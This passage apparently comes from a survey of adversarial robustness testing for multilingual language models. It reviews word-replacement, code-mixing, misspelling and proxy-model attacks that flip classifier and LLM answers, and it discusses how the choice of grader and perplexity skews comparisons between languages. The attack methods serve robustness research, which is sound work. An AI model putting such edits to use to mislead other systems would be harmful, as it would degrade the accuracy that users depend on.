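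The most likely explanation is that the Taxi1500 classifiers were weak in every language. A classifier with only 70% accuracy gets many of its right answers by a narrow margin, and almost any change of wording can overturn those. The low, medium and high groups then all look fragile, for a reason that has little to do with the language. The rest of the table fits this explanation. On SIB-200, the expected order appears for five models, all with clean accuracies of at least 78% at every level. It doesn't appear for the two smallest Goldfish models, which got between 35% and 54% right. The remaining exception is Glot500, whose success rate is highest in the medium group, where its clean accuracy is lowest (75%, compared with 79% and 80%).

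The type of text may also matter. A Bible translation is one of the few long texts available in many smaller languages, so models may handle biblical wording relatively well in those languages. Lent warns that the training data of some of the models may even include the test examples. This could help explain why the low-resource group does no worse than the high-resource group on Taxi1500 with seven of the eight models.

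If the spreads that Lent gives are standard deviations across languages, the gap of 0.13 between the low and high groups on SIB-200 is about two and a half times as large as chance variation alone would produce, while the gap of 0.06 between the medium and low groups on Taxi1500 is only about as large as chance would produce. The medium group has the highest rate with all eight models on Taxi1500, but these are not eight independent results, because all the models were tested on the same verses with the same replacement words.

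Lent also gives averages for all 70 languages, excluding any that a model had not seen in training. On this larger set, the low-resource rate for XLM-R large on SIB-200 rises from 0.39 to 0.53, while the high-resource rate hardly changes (0.24). Clean accuracy in the low-resource group also drops, from 88% to 79%. The added languages are therefore harder for the model even on unedited text, and some of the extra fragility likely comes from weaker classifiers.

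### One language or many

The smallest single-language models did worst by far. On SIB-200, they gave few correct answers before the attack, and the attack overturned 75% to 90% of those. More training text helped a great deal on this benchmark. For the 1,000-megabyte Goldfish models, the attack overturned 34% to 50% of correct answers.

Lent concludes that the two larger sizes of Goldfish are more secure than mBERT despite having fewer parameters. For word replacement, the figures support this only for the 1,000-megabyte models on SIB-200. On Taxi1500, mBERT has slightly lower rates than these models at every resource level. The 100-megabyte models are about level with mBERT on both datasets. XLM-R beats all the Goldfish models, but it is more than twice as large, so its advantage may come from its size, its many languages or both.

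Glot500 seems to offer evidence for the languages. It has the lowest success rates on Taxi1500 even though XLM-R large has more parameters, and Lent takes results like this as a sign that covering more languages makes a model more secure. But Glot500 also has a lower clean accuracy there, about 60% compared with about 70%. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share of right answers that survive gives a rough figure for accuracy after the attack:

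| Taxi1500, after the attack | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500 | 29% | 25% | 27% |
| XLM-R large | 30% | 25% | 30% |

XLM-R large still classifies at least as many verses correctly as Glot500. Glot500 loses a smaller share of its correct answers because it had fewer to begin with.

IndicBERT (26 languages), SlavicBERT (4) and CINO (8) were each trained on a small group of related or neighbouring languages. They did not consistently beat single-language models of similar size, and they seldom beat the large multilingual ones.

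Translating each text into Zulu and back, which Lent used as a baseline, changed far fewer answers than word replacement did. With XLM-R large on SIB-200, the rates were 0.13, 0.15 and 0.11 for low, medium and high resource levels. Lent infers that tests based on machine translation may understate the danger. However, the translation method produces only one altered version of each text, while the word-replacement software can try dozens of candidates for every word.

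Translation quality varies between languages, so these edits were not equally strong either. With mBERT, the rates on SIB-200 were 0.34, 0.23 and 0.14. Most of this gap must come from mBERT itself rather than from worse translations in low-resource languages, because XLM-R large was given essentially the same translations and showed no such pattern.

### Words from other languages

Many bilingual people use words from two languages in one sentence, which linguists call code-mixing. In *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street* (2021), Tan and Joty used code-mixing to attack multilingual encoders. They fine-tuned the encoders on English inference examples, then replaced parts of the English test sentences with their equivalents in other languages.

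The first method, PolyGloss, looks up single words in bilingual dictionaries. A word can have several translations, so PolyGloss keeps only those that also occur in a translation of the whole sentence. The second method, Bumblebee, matches the words of the English sentence with those of its translation and replaces English phrases with the matching translated ones, so it needs no dictionary. Both methods go through the sentence and keep the replacements that most increase the model's error. Bumblebee can replace longer phrases, so some of its edits change more than a few words.

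One of their examples pairs "We didn't know where they were going" with "We didn't know where the people were traveling to". XLM-R correctly classified the second sentence as following from the first. When the end of the second sentence became "les gens allaient", the model labeled the pair "neutral" instead.

Bumblebee, using all the XNLI languages at once, reduced the accuracy of XLM-R large from 79.9% to 8.2%, while random phrase replacement reduced it only to 75.0%. The accuracy of the smaller XLM-R base fell from 74.1% to 65.2% with random replacement and to 3.5% with Bumblebee. This is an extreme test, since few people mix fifteen languages in a sentence. Both Bumblebee results are well below the 33% expected from guessing, so each model lost more than 150% of its original above-chance accuracy.

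Tan and Joty also tested XLM-R base on English text mixed with one other language at a time. The table groups the 19 languages by accuracy after the attack.

| Accuracy | Language mixed into English |
|---|---|
| 54% to 56% | Romanian (56.3), Turkish (55.8), German (55.4), Bulgarian (54.9), Russian (54.3) |
| 50% to 53% | Thai (52.4), Greek (52.4), Chinese (52.2), Arabic (51.5), Indonesian (50.9), Spanish (50.1) |
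| 48% to 50% | Afrikaans (49.3), French (49.0), Hindi (48.6) |
| 40% to 43% | Urdu (42.1), Albanian (40.1) |
| 36% to 39% | Swahili (38.5), Filipino (37.0), Vietnamese (36.3) |

Resource level only partly explains the order. Swahili and Albanian are near the bottom, as expected, but so is Vietnamese, which is in the same resource class as Turkish. Script also matters. When the software wrote the Hindi words in Latin letters, accuracy fell from 48.6% to 30.0%.

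These edits were stronger in some languages than in others. The matching software works better between languages with similar word order, so it finds better replacements for French than for Chinese. In Chinese, it often paired "the" with a character that marks possession. A separate rule, which also depends on word order, blocks replacements that would disrupt a phrase's syntax. Professionals translated the text into the XNLI languages, and software translated it into the other five. Tan and Joty concede that they cannot guarantee that the edits preserve the meaning.

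The clean figures are averages over tests in several languages, but the edited sentences are partly English, which the models usually handle best. The difference in accuracy between the two therefore probably understates the loss.

Some of the accuracy loss occurs because a model can do fairly well on inference tests by checking whether the two sentences share words, and translating a word in one of them removes the match. Tan and Joty tested this without an attack by giving XLM-R base the two sentences in different languages, and its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 66.1%. A model they had trained on text that randomly mixed languages lost only about 1.6 points. When they attacked that model with Swahili words, its accuracy was 58.6%, compared with 38.5% without the training.

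### Names and context words in 21 languages

Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Robustness to Lower-Resource Languages on Adversarial Datasets*, edited test sentences in lower-resource languages. They chose 13 pairs of languages that share vocabulary, such as Spanish and Asturian. The study reports test results for 13 of its 21 languages. The other eight, including English and Spanish, supplied training data.

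mBERT and XLM-R base were fine-tuned on either the lower-resource language or its higher-resource partner, for two tasks. In named-entity recognition, the model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. In section-title prediction, the model is given a passage from a Wikipedia article and must choose its heading from four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

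For the title task, the software replaced words in the test passages that also occurred in the training text. Each replacement was the most similar word, according to the model's own embeddings, among those that occurred only in the test passages. The table shows XLM-R's results after training on the partner language. The third column is the share of words in the test passages that also occur in the partner language's training text and so could be replaced.

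| Test language | Trained on | Shared words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Above-chance loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Arabic | 2% | 75.8% | 75.0% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Breton | French | 9% | 59.3% | 54.0% | 5.3 | 15% |
| Farsi | Arabic | 15% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 4.1 | 8% |
| Welsh | English | 17% | 61.7% | 58.8% | 2.9 | 8% |
| Catalan | Spanish | 17% | 72.8% | 66.2% | 6.6 | 14% |
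| Afrikaans | Dutch | 23% | 75.4% | 71.6% | 3.8 | 8% |
| Occitan | French | 23% | 66.5% | 59.1% | 7.4 | 18% |
| Slovak | Czech | 24% | 80.3% | 73.3% | 7.0 | 13% |
| Aragonese | Spanish | 25% | 77.0% | 55.0% | 22.0 | 42% |
| Sicilian | Italian | 26% | 60.7% | 46.8% | 13.9 | 39% |
| Scots | English | 29% | 75.5% | 62.5% | 13.0 | 26% |
| Asturian | Spanish | 30% | 76.7% | 59.6% | 17.1 | 33% |
| Malay | Indonesian | 36% | 78.3% | 58.4% | 19.9 | 37% |

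Catalan and Breton show the same pattern as the invented languages A and B. Catalan loses more points, both have a relative drop of 9%, and Breton loses slightly more of its above-chance accuracy. The order of Malay and Sicilian also reverses between the last two columns.

Some languages were edited more heavily than others. Hindi appears to be the most robust language in the table because it shares hardly any written words with Arabic, so the software had almost nothing to replace. Across the 13 languages, the correlation between the proportion of shared words and the points lost is about 0.78, where 1 would be perfect. Much of the apparent difference in robustness therefore comes from how much of the text could change. But losses also vary among languages with similar proportions of shared words. Afrikaans, Occitan, Slovak, Aragonese and Sicilian all have between 23% and 26%, and their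 losses range from 3.8 to 22.0 points. With mBERT, the range for the same five languages is only 4.7 to 9.8 points, so the model matters as well.

These edits also may not all preserve the label. In English examples, "journalist" became "lawyer" and "hijackers" became "males". A Persian speaker found that the replacements often just looked or sounded like the original words, as with the words for "story" and "headache". In Breton, random replacements lowered accuracy about as much as supposedly similar ones.

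For named-entity recognition, the software replaced names, the words around them, or both. The score is F1, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. Replacing both kinds of word lowered the scores of XLM-R models trained on the test language itself by an average of 17.6 points, compared with 4.3 for models trained on the partner language. For the models trained on the test language, scores fell from 92.4 to 59.5 for Malay, from 94.2 to 66.1 for Aragonese and from 90.9 to 67.8 for Welsh, but only from 93.8 to 89.8 for Occitan.

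Manafi and Krishnaswamy interpret the smaller loss as a sign that transfer from a related language may make a model somewhat more robust. A simpler explanation is that fewer words were replaced. The software replaces words that the model could have seen in its training data, and a Malay test set shares more words with Malay training data than with Indonesian training data. The models trained on a partner language also started from much lower scores.

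Some replacements made the task easier. When the software replaced place names in Sicilian text, the F1 score of XLM-R trained on Italian rose from 60.8 to 74.0. Many of the original names were three to six tokens long, while most replacements were two, and shorter names are easier to mark correctly.

### Misspelled words from Wikipedia

None of these edits resembles the mistakes people make when they type. To get realistic errors, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, searched Wikipedia's edit history for words that an editor had corrected by a single letter. They collected between 3,300 and 15,000 errors for each of six languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish.

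Most of these edits are typing errors, not token replacements in the strict sense. But the software also swaps whole words from a list, and some of the errors are real words in the wrong form, such as "veut" for "veux" in French.

The researchers fine-tuned nine models with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters on examples from all six languages together. The models were mBERT, XLM-R base, five sizes of Google's mT5, and two generative models, Falcon and BLOOM. The software then replaced up to four words per example at random. The models lost about 5 points of accuracy on average on XNLI, and less than 1 on a test of short voice commands. For named-entity recognition, the software imitated keyboard slips instead of Wikipedia's errors, which rarely involve names.

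The table shows the XNLI results for XLM-R base and the largest mT5. The last two columns give the accuracy loss divided by the number of misspelled words per example.

| Language | Misspelled words per example | Points lost, XLM-R | Points lost, mT5-13B | Points per misspelled word, XLM-R | Points per misspelled word, mT5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.8 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| German | 3.4 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
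| Spanish | 3.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| French | 3.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Hindi | 2.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Turkish | 3.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

English loses the most accuracy with both models, although its resource level would suggest the opposite. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors inserted and the kinds of words affected. The number of errors explains only part of the result, since English also loses the most per misspelled word with XLM-R. With mT5-13B, Hindi loses the most per misspelled word. Dividing the loss by the number of errors is crude, because a fourth error may do less harm than the first. Differences between languages of less than about a point may also be due to chance.

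With mT5-13B, English loses slightly more points of accuracy than Hindi, but a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy (9.1%, compared with 10.0% for Hindi).

Comparing model sizes by points lost has a similar problem. On XNLI, the smallest mT5 loses 4.5 points on average and the largest loses 4.4, but the smallest started at only 69% accuracy, compared with 87% for the largest. The smallest therefore loses 13% of its above-chance accuracy, while the largest loses 8%. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues write that the smallest mT5 is the most vulnerable of the five, but it has the second-smallest average drop in points over all tasks, which is the measure they use.

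An earlier study, *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022), took more care to choose realistic error rates. It also collected errors from Wikipedia edits, but the team asked language experts how many errors a text could contain and still look like something a hurried or non-native writer might produce. For questions about flights, the experts accepted errors in up to 20% of the words in German, 10% in French and Spanish, and 5% in Hindi. They found the Chinese and Japanese text unrealistic at every rate tried, so the team left out both languages.

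For XNLI, the experts considered error rates above 5% unrealistic, partly because higher rates sometimes changed the correct label. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues misspelled between 9% and 15% of the words in the same dataset, so their losses of around 5 points are probably larger than ordinary typing errors would cause. At the 5% rate, Stickland and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.4% for XLM-R base and from 70.8% to 68.4% for mBERT. These are averages over several languages, so they do not show which language lost most.

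Going by the experts' judgements, misspelling one word in ten would be realistic in French, too much in Hindi and less than readers would accept in German. Equally strong edits could therefore mean either the same number of errors in every language or equally believable ones, and a tester cannot always achieve both.

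## Accuracy loss in generative models

Many commercial services for generative models return only text, without the label probabilities that a fine-tuned classifier gives. A tester then needs another way to choose the replacements and must also decide how to judge whether the reply has become worse. Either choice can make a model look more robust in one language than in another.

### Choosing words without label probabilities

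TextFooler needs label probabilities to find the most important words. Without them, the simplest solution is to have another model generate replacements for randomly chosen words before the victim model receives the text. Such edits usually do less harm than targeted ones, as the experiments on BERT showed. Their strength also depends on how good the editing model is in each language. A poor Thai model may produce nonsense that ruins the sentence, while a good German one produces harmless synonyms. Comparing victim models is safer than comparing languages, because all the victim models can receive the same edited texts.

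A tester can also use a smaller model's probabilities to choose which words to alter. In *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025) used a small "proxy" model to find the important words in Polish texts, then altered characters or words and gave the results to several large language models, whose predictions changed drastically. The method works only if the two models rely on the same words. If a proxy performs better in Polish than in Swahili, it will pick worse targets in Swahili, and the model being tested will appear more robust there than it is.

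Another option is to send the victim model many edited versions of a text and check whether its answer changes. But generative models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same text can get different answers. Suppose a model labels a sentence "health" 90% of the time and "politics" 10% of the time. Two runs on the unedited sentence will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A tester who compares one run before the edit with one run after it will also attribute these disagreements to the edit. The error is larger in languages where the model is less certain.

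### Grading the reply

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade because software only has to find the chosen letter, but even this can fail. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) gave law exam questions to a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model often didn't follow the required answer format, so they had to extract some of the answers by hand. On open questions, it sometimes answered English questions in German, probably because the Swiss exams contained German legal terms. A strict program would have marked correct answers as wrong, and more often in some languages than in others.

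Software can score a free-text reply by counting the words it shares with a reference answer, but this penalises correct answers that use different words. The penalty is larger in languages such as Turkish, where nouns take many endings and a correct answer may not match the reference exactly. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to grade the reply, but that model's abilities also vary between languages.

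Accuracy also depends on how the prompt is worded. Ioannou and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, judge whether clauses in online terms of service were fair to consumers. With a plain prompt, it was right about 52% of the time in Polish and 44% in English. When the prompt told it not to hesitate to call a clause unfair, it was right 65% of the time in Polish and 66% in English. The 8-point lead for Polish disappeared although the clauses were the same, so a ranking of languages may hold for only one version of the prompt.

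### Gemini 1.5 Flash on reading questions

Ioannou and colleagues also ran the clearest per-language test of a generative model. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 200 XQuAD questions in each of seven languages, first with the original text and then with edited text. The editing software aimed to replace 30% of the tokens, about twice the average share of words replaced in Lent's tests. It chose the tokens at random, without feedback from Gemini, and took the replacements from a BERT model for each language. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a newer model, graded each reply from 1 to 5 against the reference answer.

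| Language | Before | After | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.94 | 3.88 | 1.06 |
| Russian | 4.78 | just under 4.13 | over 0.65 |
| Thai | 4.74 | 4.13 | 0.61 |
| Greek | 4.73 | between 3.52 and 4.13 | 0.60 to 1.21 |
| Chinese | 4.68 | just under 4.13 | over 0.55 |
| Arabic | 4.67 | between 3.52 and 4.13 | 0.54 to 1.15 |
| Turkish | 4.61 | 3.52 | 1.09 |

The edit widened the gap between the best and worst languages from 0.33 to 0.61 points, although Ioannou and colleagues conclude that it narrows the gap between languages. English did lose its lead, going from 0.16 points ahead of Russian before the edit to 0.25 points behind Thai after it. But the gap between English and Turkish also grew slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36 points.

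The English score had little room to rise because it started close to the maximum of 5. Turkish started lowest and still lost slightly more, so this ceiling does not explain the whole pattern. With 200 questions, the English score after the edit has a margin of error of about 0.23. If the Thai grades vary about as much as the English ones, the difference between English and Thai could be due to chance, but the difference between Thai and Turkish probably is not.

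The grades after the edit vary widely, with standard deviations of 1.67 in English and 1.83 in Turkish. Grades can only vary that much if many are near 1 and many near 5. The average therefore fell mainly because some answers became badly wrong, not because all became slightly worse.

Some of those answers may have been right for the altered text that Gemini received. In XQuAD, the answer is a phrase from the paragraph. If the paragraph states that a hospital opened in March, BERT can easily suggest "May" instead, because any month fits the gap. A careful reader of the altered text would then answer "May" and get a low score. At the stated replacement rate of 30%, about 30% of one-word answers would change, and about 66% of three-word answers would have at least one word changed (1 − 0.7³).

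As in Lent's tests, the edits may have been weaker in languages written without spaces. Here those were Thai and Chinese, which had two of the three highest scores after the edits. The BERT models may also differ in quality between languages. Ioannou and colleagues do not report the share of words changed in each language, so readers cannot tell how much of Thai's small loss is due to Gemini's robustness.

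### The same method on an inference test

On XNLI, token replacement narrowed the accuracy gap between languages. Ioannou and colleagues replaced 15% of the tokens in 200 sentence pairs in each of six languages. Before the replacement, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 73% of the pairs right in English and Spanish, 70% in Greek, 69% in French, 67% in Bulgarian and 56% in Thai. Afterwards, it got between 43% and 47% right in all six languages.

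The scores moved closer together mainly because Gemini now answered "neutral" to most pairs in every language except Thai, and a model that always gave this answer would be right about a third of the time in any language. "Neutral" may also often have been the correct answer, since replacing words without checking their meaning can easily remove an entailment or a contradiction, as when "kid" becomes "girl". The test counted such answers as mistakes because the official labels still described the original sentences.

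Thai looks the most robust in absolute terms, with a loss of 9 to 13 points compared with 26 to 30 for English. It also lost a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy than English did (40% to 57%, compared with 65% to 76%). But answers were least stable in Thai and most stable in English. The researchers ran each edited pair 25 times, and in Thai the most common answer appeared in only 67% of the runs on average. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of Gemini's randomness, but with only 200 pairs the margin of error is still about 7 points, so little can be concluded from the order of the six languages after the edit.

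The 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, a smaller model, is an extreme example of the same problem. Before the edit, it got 52% right in English, 47% in Bulgarian, 45% in Greek, 43% in French, 41% in Spanish and 34% in Thai. In percentage terms, the edit reduced accuracy least in English. Ioannou and colleagues were surprised that the model was less robust in French and Spanish than in Greek and Thai. In Thai, the model had little accuracy to lose because it already answered "entailment" to nearly every pair, which is no better than guessing.

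### How graders react to edited text

A language model that grades replies can distort a comparison if it detects mistakes more readily in some languages than in others. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao et al., 2025) tested ten models as graders in seven languages, comparing their grades with reference scores for 500 texts per language. Agreement was closest in English or German for nine of the models and in French for Llama-3.1-8B. It was weakest in Telugu for every model except GLM-4-9B, which did worst in Bengali.

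The researchers then edited titles and summaries and measured how far the grades fell. Two of the title edits were replacements. One replaced a word with a different entity, such as another person or place, which made the title false. The other replaced an ordinary word or phrase with an uncommon one. The table gives the average number of points, on a scale from 1 to 5, that two of the graders took off, and the correlation between Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades and the reference scores in the first experiment.

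| Language | Correlation, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Different entity, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Different entity, ChatGPT-3.5 | Uncommon word, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Uncommon word, ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.77 | 2.10 | 1.14 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| German | 0.76 | 1.68 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.76 | 1.64 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Hindi | 0.75 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Urdu | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.60 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
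| Bengali | 0.74 | 1.72 | 1.35 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Telugu | 0.67 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

A good grader should react strongly to a false title, unlike a victim model given a synonym. Gemini 1.5 Pro deducted 2.10 points for false titles in English but only 1.56 in Telugu. Suppose that word replacement makes 40% of a victim model's answers wrong in each language, and that the grader deducts these amounts for each wrong answer. The average grade would fall by 0.84 points in English and 0.62 in Telugu. The victim model would seem more robust in Telugu, even though it made the same number of mistakes in both languages.

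That difference of 0.22 points is almost as large as the gap between English and Thai in the edited XQuAD test. The comparison is rough because the XQuAD test used a different Gemini model as its grader and because Chang and colleagues did not test Thai or Turkish.

An uncommon word should lower a title's grade less than a word that makes the title false. Some deduction is reasonable, since simplicity was one of the grading criteria, but ChatGPT-3.5 deducted 0.65 points in Urdu and only 0.12 in German. In summaries, replacing a word with a more general one (such as "hearing" with "meeting") changed the average grade from either model by at most 0.11 points in any language. The two graders disagree about which languages lose the most points, and a test with only one grader would not reveal this.

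Chang and colleagues argue that most graders react more strongly to edits in the language they grade best. The results for ChatGPT-3.5 only partly fit this. Its scores agreed best with the reference scores in German, and it reacted most to edited summaries in that language. But it reacted least to edited German titles, deducting an average of 0.34 points across all six kinds of edit, compared with 1.20 for Urdu titles. A grader can also react strongly because it scores unfamiliar text harshly.

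The texts may account for some of the variation. GPT-4o translated the originals into Bengali, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu, and a clumsy translation that starts with a low grade can lose fewer points. People reviewed the edited versions, but the low-resource texts were still machine translations, unlike the English, French and German ones.

Giving the grader a reference answer, as Ioannou and colleagues did, can make the differences between languages larger. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reference answer left the correlation almost unchanged in English but lowered it by 0.20 in Telugu, to about 0.47. For short factual answers such as those in XQuAD, a reference answer probably helps more than it harms, because usually only one phrase is correct. For essays, the drop in Telugu is a good reason to test the grader in each language before using it.

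### Newer models

The newest model with results in more than one language is the May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those results cover only English and German. On the unedited law exams, it answered 74% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in English and 51% in German, compared with 48% and 40% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Replacing 15% of the tokens lowered both models' scores, with larger drops on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Scores remained higher in English than in German.

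Ioannou and colleagues also inserted random characters into the questions for the newer model. This allows a comparison between the two languages, although it is not token replacement. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change in English but fell by 4 points in German, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 questions per language. Grades for open questions fell by 0.12 points in English and 0.43 in German. The difference in grades is harder to attribute to chance, though the grader's weaknesses in German may contribute to it.

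No known word-replacement test compares languages on the leading models of 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash is several generations behind them, and the proxy attacks by Chrabąszcz and colleagues cover one language. Current models would probably start with higher accuracy on XQuAD and XNLI, but that does not show how much they would keep after an edit, or whether they would lose the same amount in every language.

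### Replacing one token in the answer

Researchers can also replace a token in the text a model is writing. Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* to study why a model sometimes answers in the wrong language. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B, a 2024 Meta model that often replied in English to questions in other languages.

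One study used language-identification software to find the "confusion point", the first token of a reply that belongs to an unintended language. It replaced that token in Llama3-8B's replies with the one a multilingually trained version of the model had produced for the same prompt, then let Llama3-8B continue. This raised the share of replies with every line in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%, averaged over 15 languages. The multilingual version reached 96.8%.

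The table leaves out English, where the share was about 99% with and without the replacement. The last column gives the improvement as a proportion of the replies that originally failed.

| Language | Original | One token replaced | Multilingual version | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 73.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 79% |
| Italian | 34.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% | 79% |
| Portuguese | 71.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% | 76% |
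| Russian | 28.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 70% |
| French | 59.3% | 84.0% | 95.9% | 61% |
| Indonesian | 22.0% | 67.0% | 88.8% | 58% |
| Vietnamese | 11.0% | 62.0% | 97.9% | 57% |
| Arabic | 33.0% | 71.0% | 98.3% | 57% |
| German | 19.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 51% |
| Chinese | 19.3% | 57.3% | 88.8% | 47% |
| Japanese | 14.0% | 50.0% | 93.5% | 42% |
| Hindi | 8.0% | 37.0% | 97.0% | 32% |
| Korean | 23.0% | 45.0% | 100.0% | 29% |
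| Turkish | 33.0% | 50.0% | 95.8% | 25% |

One token can have such a large effect because a generative model treats its own output as part of the input for the next step. For a prompt x and a reply with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the reply is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Replacing y₁ changes what every later factor is conditioned on. Suppose a user asks in German what concrete is, and the model begins its reply with "Concrete". The next word will most likely be "is", and each further English word makes another one more likely. If the software replaces "Concrete" with the German "Beton", "ist" becomes the likely continuation, and the rest of the answer can change too.

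Nie and colleagues also used a tool that converts the state of each layer (one of the steps through which a model processes text) into the tokens the model would predict at that stage. In Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, English tokens dominated the top ten predictions in the early and middle layers. Tokens of the right language overtook them in the last few layers when the reply stayed in that language, but not when the model switched to English. This suggests that the switch often happens late, when the model turns a partly worked-out answer into words, which would explain why correcting a single word is often enough.

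The repair often fails because the model can slip back into English later, and one line in the wrong language makes the whole reply count as a failure. Nie and colleagues point out that their method does not show the most that such replacements could achieve. The prompts also differed between languages, which matters because longer replies give a model more chances to switch. The German, Italian, Indonesian and Vietnamese prompts came from a collection that includes requests for 500-word essays, while the Japanese and Korean prompts came from one with questions such as what concrete is made of. Nine of the languages had only 100 prompts each, so small differences between them mean little.

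This experiment differs from a robustness test on inputs. The researchers started with failures instead of correct answers, and checked whether changing the language of one token improved the rest of the reply. Their measure covers only the language of the reply, so fluent Vietnamese with the wrong facts would count as a success. The experiment also requires control over the model during generation, which someone who only sends it an edited question does not have. A large gain for a language in the table therefore does not necessarily mean that the model performs well when words in a question are replaced in that language. The gains also do not apply to later models, since Llama3.1-8B already answered almost entirely in the right language in the preliminary tests by Nie and colleagues.

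## Perplexity as a check on fluency

Accuracy figures don't show whether successful edits are fluent, and speakers found most of Lent's edited sentences awkward or ungrammatical. When no speakers are available, testers usually rely on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is. Fluent text is often predictable, but some fluent sentences are surprising and some predictable ones are ungrammatical.

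### From surprisal to perplexity

The surprisal of a token wᵢ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a generative model gave it after the preceding tokens:

s(wᵢ) = −ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has 6.9. The surprisals of all n tokens add up to the sentence surprisal S, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average per token:

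PPL = exp(S / n)

A model that had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 20.

Suppose a 20-token sentence has a total surprisal of 60 nats, and replacing one word adds 6 nats. Some of the increase may come from later words, which can become harder to predict after the new word. The surprisal of earlier words does not change, because the model predicts each word only from the words before it.

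| Version | Tokens | Sentence surprisal | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 60 nats | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| Edited, new word is one token | 20 | 66 nats | 3.30 | 27.1 |
| Edited, new word is four tokens | 23 | 66 nats | 2.87 | 17.6 |

Both edits make the sentence about 400 times less probable (e⁶ ≈ 403), but perplexity rises in one case and falls in the other. The longer word is split into four tokens, so its surprisal is averaged over more tokens, and the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict from the first. If an edit adds k tokens, perplexity falls whenever the added surprisal is less than k times the original average per token. For the longer word, the limit is 3 × 3 = 9 nats, so the edit could make the sentence about 8,000 times less probable without raising its perplexity.

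### Scores from masked models

A masked language model such as BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, so it does not produce these left-to-right probabilities. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) uses a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood. The software hides one token at a time, records the probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and adds up the logarithms:

PLL = Σ ln P(wₜ | all the other tokens)

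The corresponding pseudo-perplexity is exp(−PLL / n). PLL is not the logarithm of the sentence's true probability, because neighbouring words help to predict each other. In "Hong Kong", each word is almost certain when the other is visible, so the name looks predictable even in contexts where it is unexpected. The method still works well for choosing between candidate sentences, and BERT's scores matched or beat those of GPT-2, a generative model of similar size.

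Words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces cause the same problem. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the original method gives such words inflated scores. For example, if a tokenizer splits "infirmary" into "inf", "irm" and "ary", and the original method hides only "irm", the model can easily guess it from the other two pieces. Kauf and Ivanova's correction also hides the pieces to the right of the target within the same word, so the model has to predict "inf" without seeing "irm" or "ary". This worked better than both the original method and hiding the whole word each time.

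The correction matters for token replacement because the new word is often rarer than the old one, and so more likely to be split into several pieces. The original method would make some of these words look more predictable than they are.

Perplexity from a left-to-right model is not comparable with pseudo-perplexity from a masked model. *SLING* (2022), a test of language models' knowledge of Chinese, uses both measures. It avoids the problem by comparing only the two sentences of a pair under the same model and counting the one with the lower value as the model's choice.

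### How testers use the score

A tester first chooses a scoring model, which does not have to be the victim model. *MSDT* (2022), a paper on defending classifiers against edited text, names GPT-2 as the most common choice and treats lower perplexity as a sign of greater fluency. GPT-2 was trained mainly on English text, so a multilingual test needs a different scoring model.

The tester then scores each text before and after the edit. One way to report the result is the ratio of the two perplexities:

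ratio = PPL(edited) / PPL(original) = exp(S′/n′ − S/n)

Here S′ and n′ are the surprisal and token count of the edited text. In the worked example, the ratio is 1.35 when the new word is one token and 0.88 when it is four tokens.

Another way is to discard every edited text whose perplexity is above a threshold. A threshold of 25 would reject the one-token edit and accept the four-token edit. It would also reject many unedited sentences about unusual subjects. A limit on the ratio avoids this problem, because an unusual subject makes both versions harder to predict.

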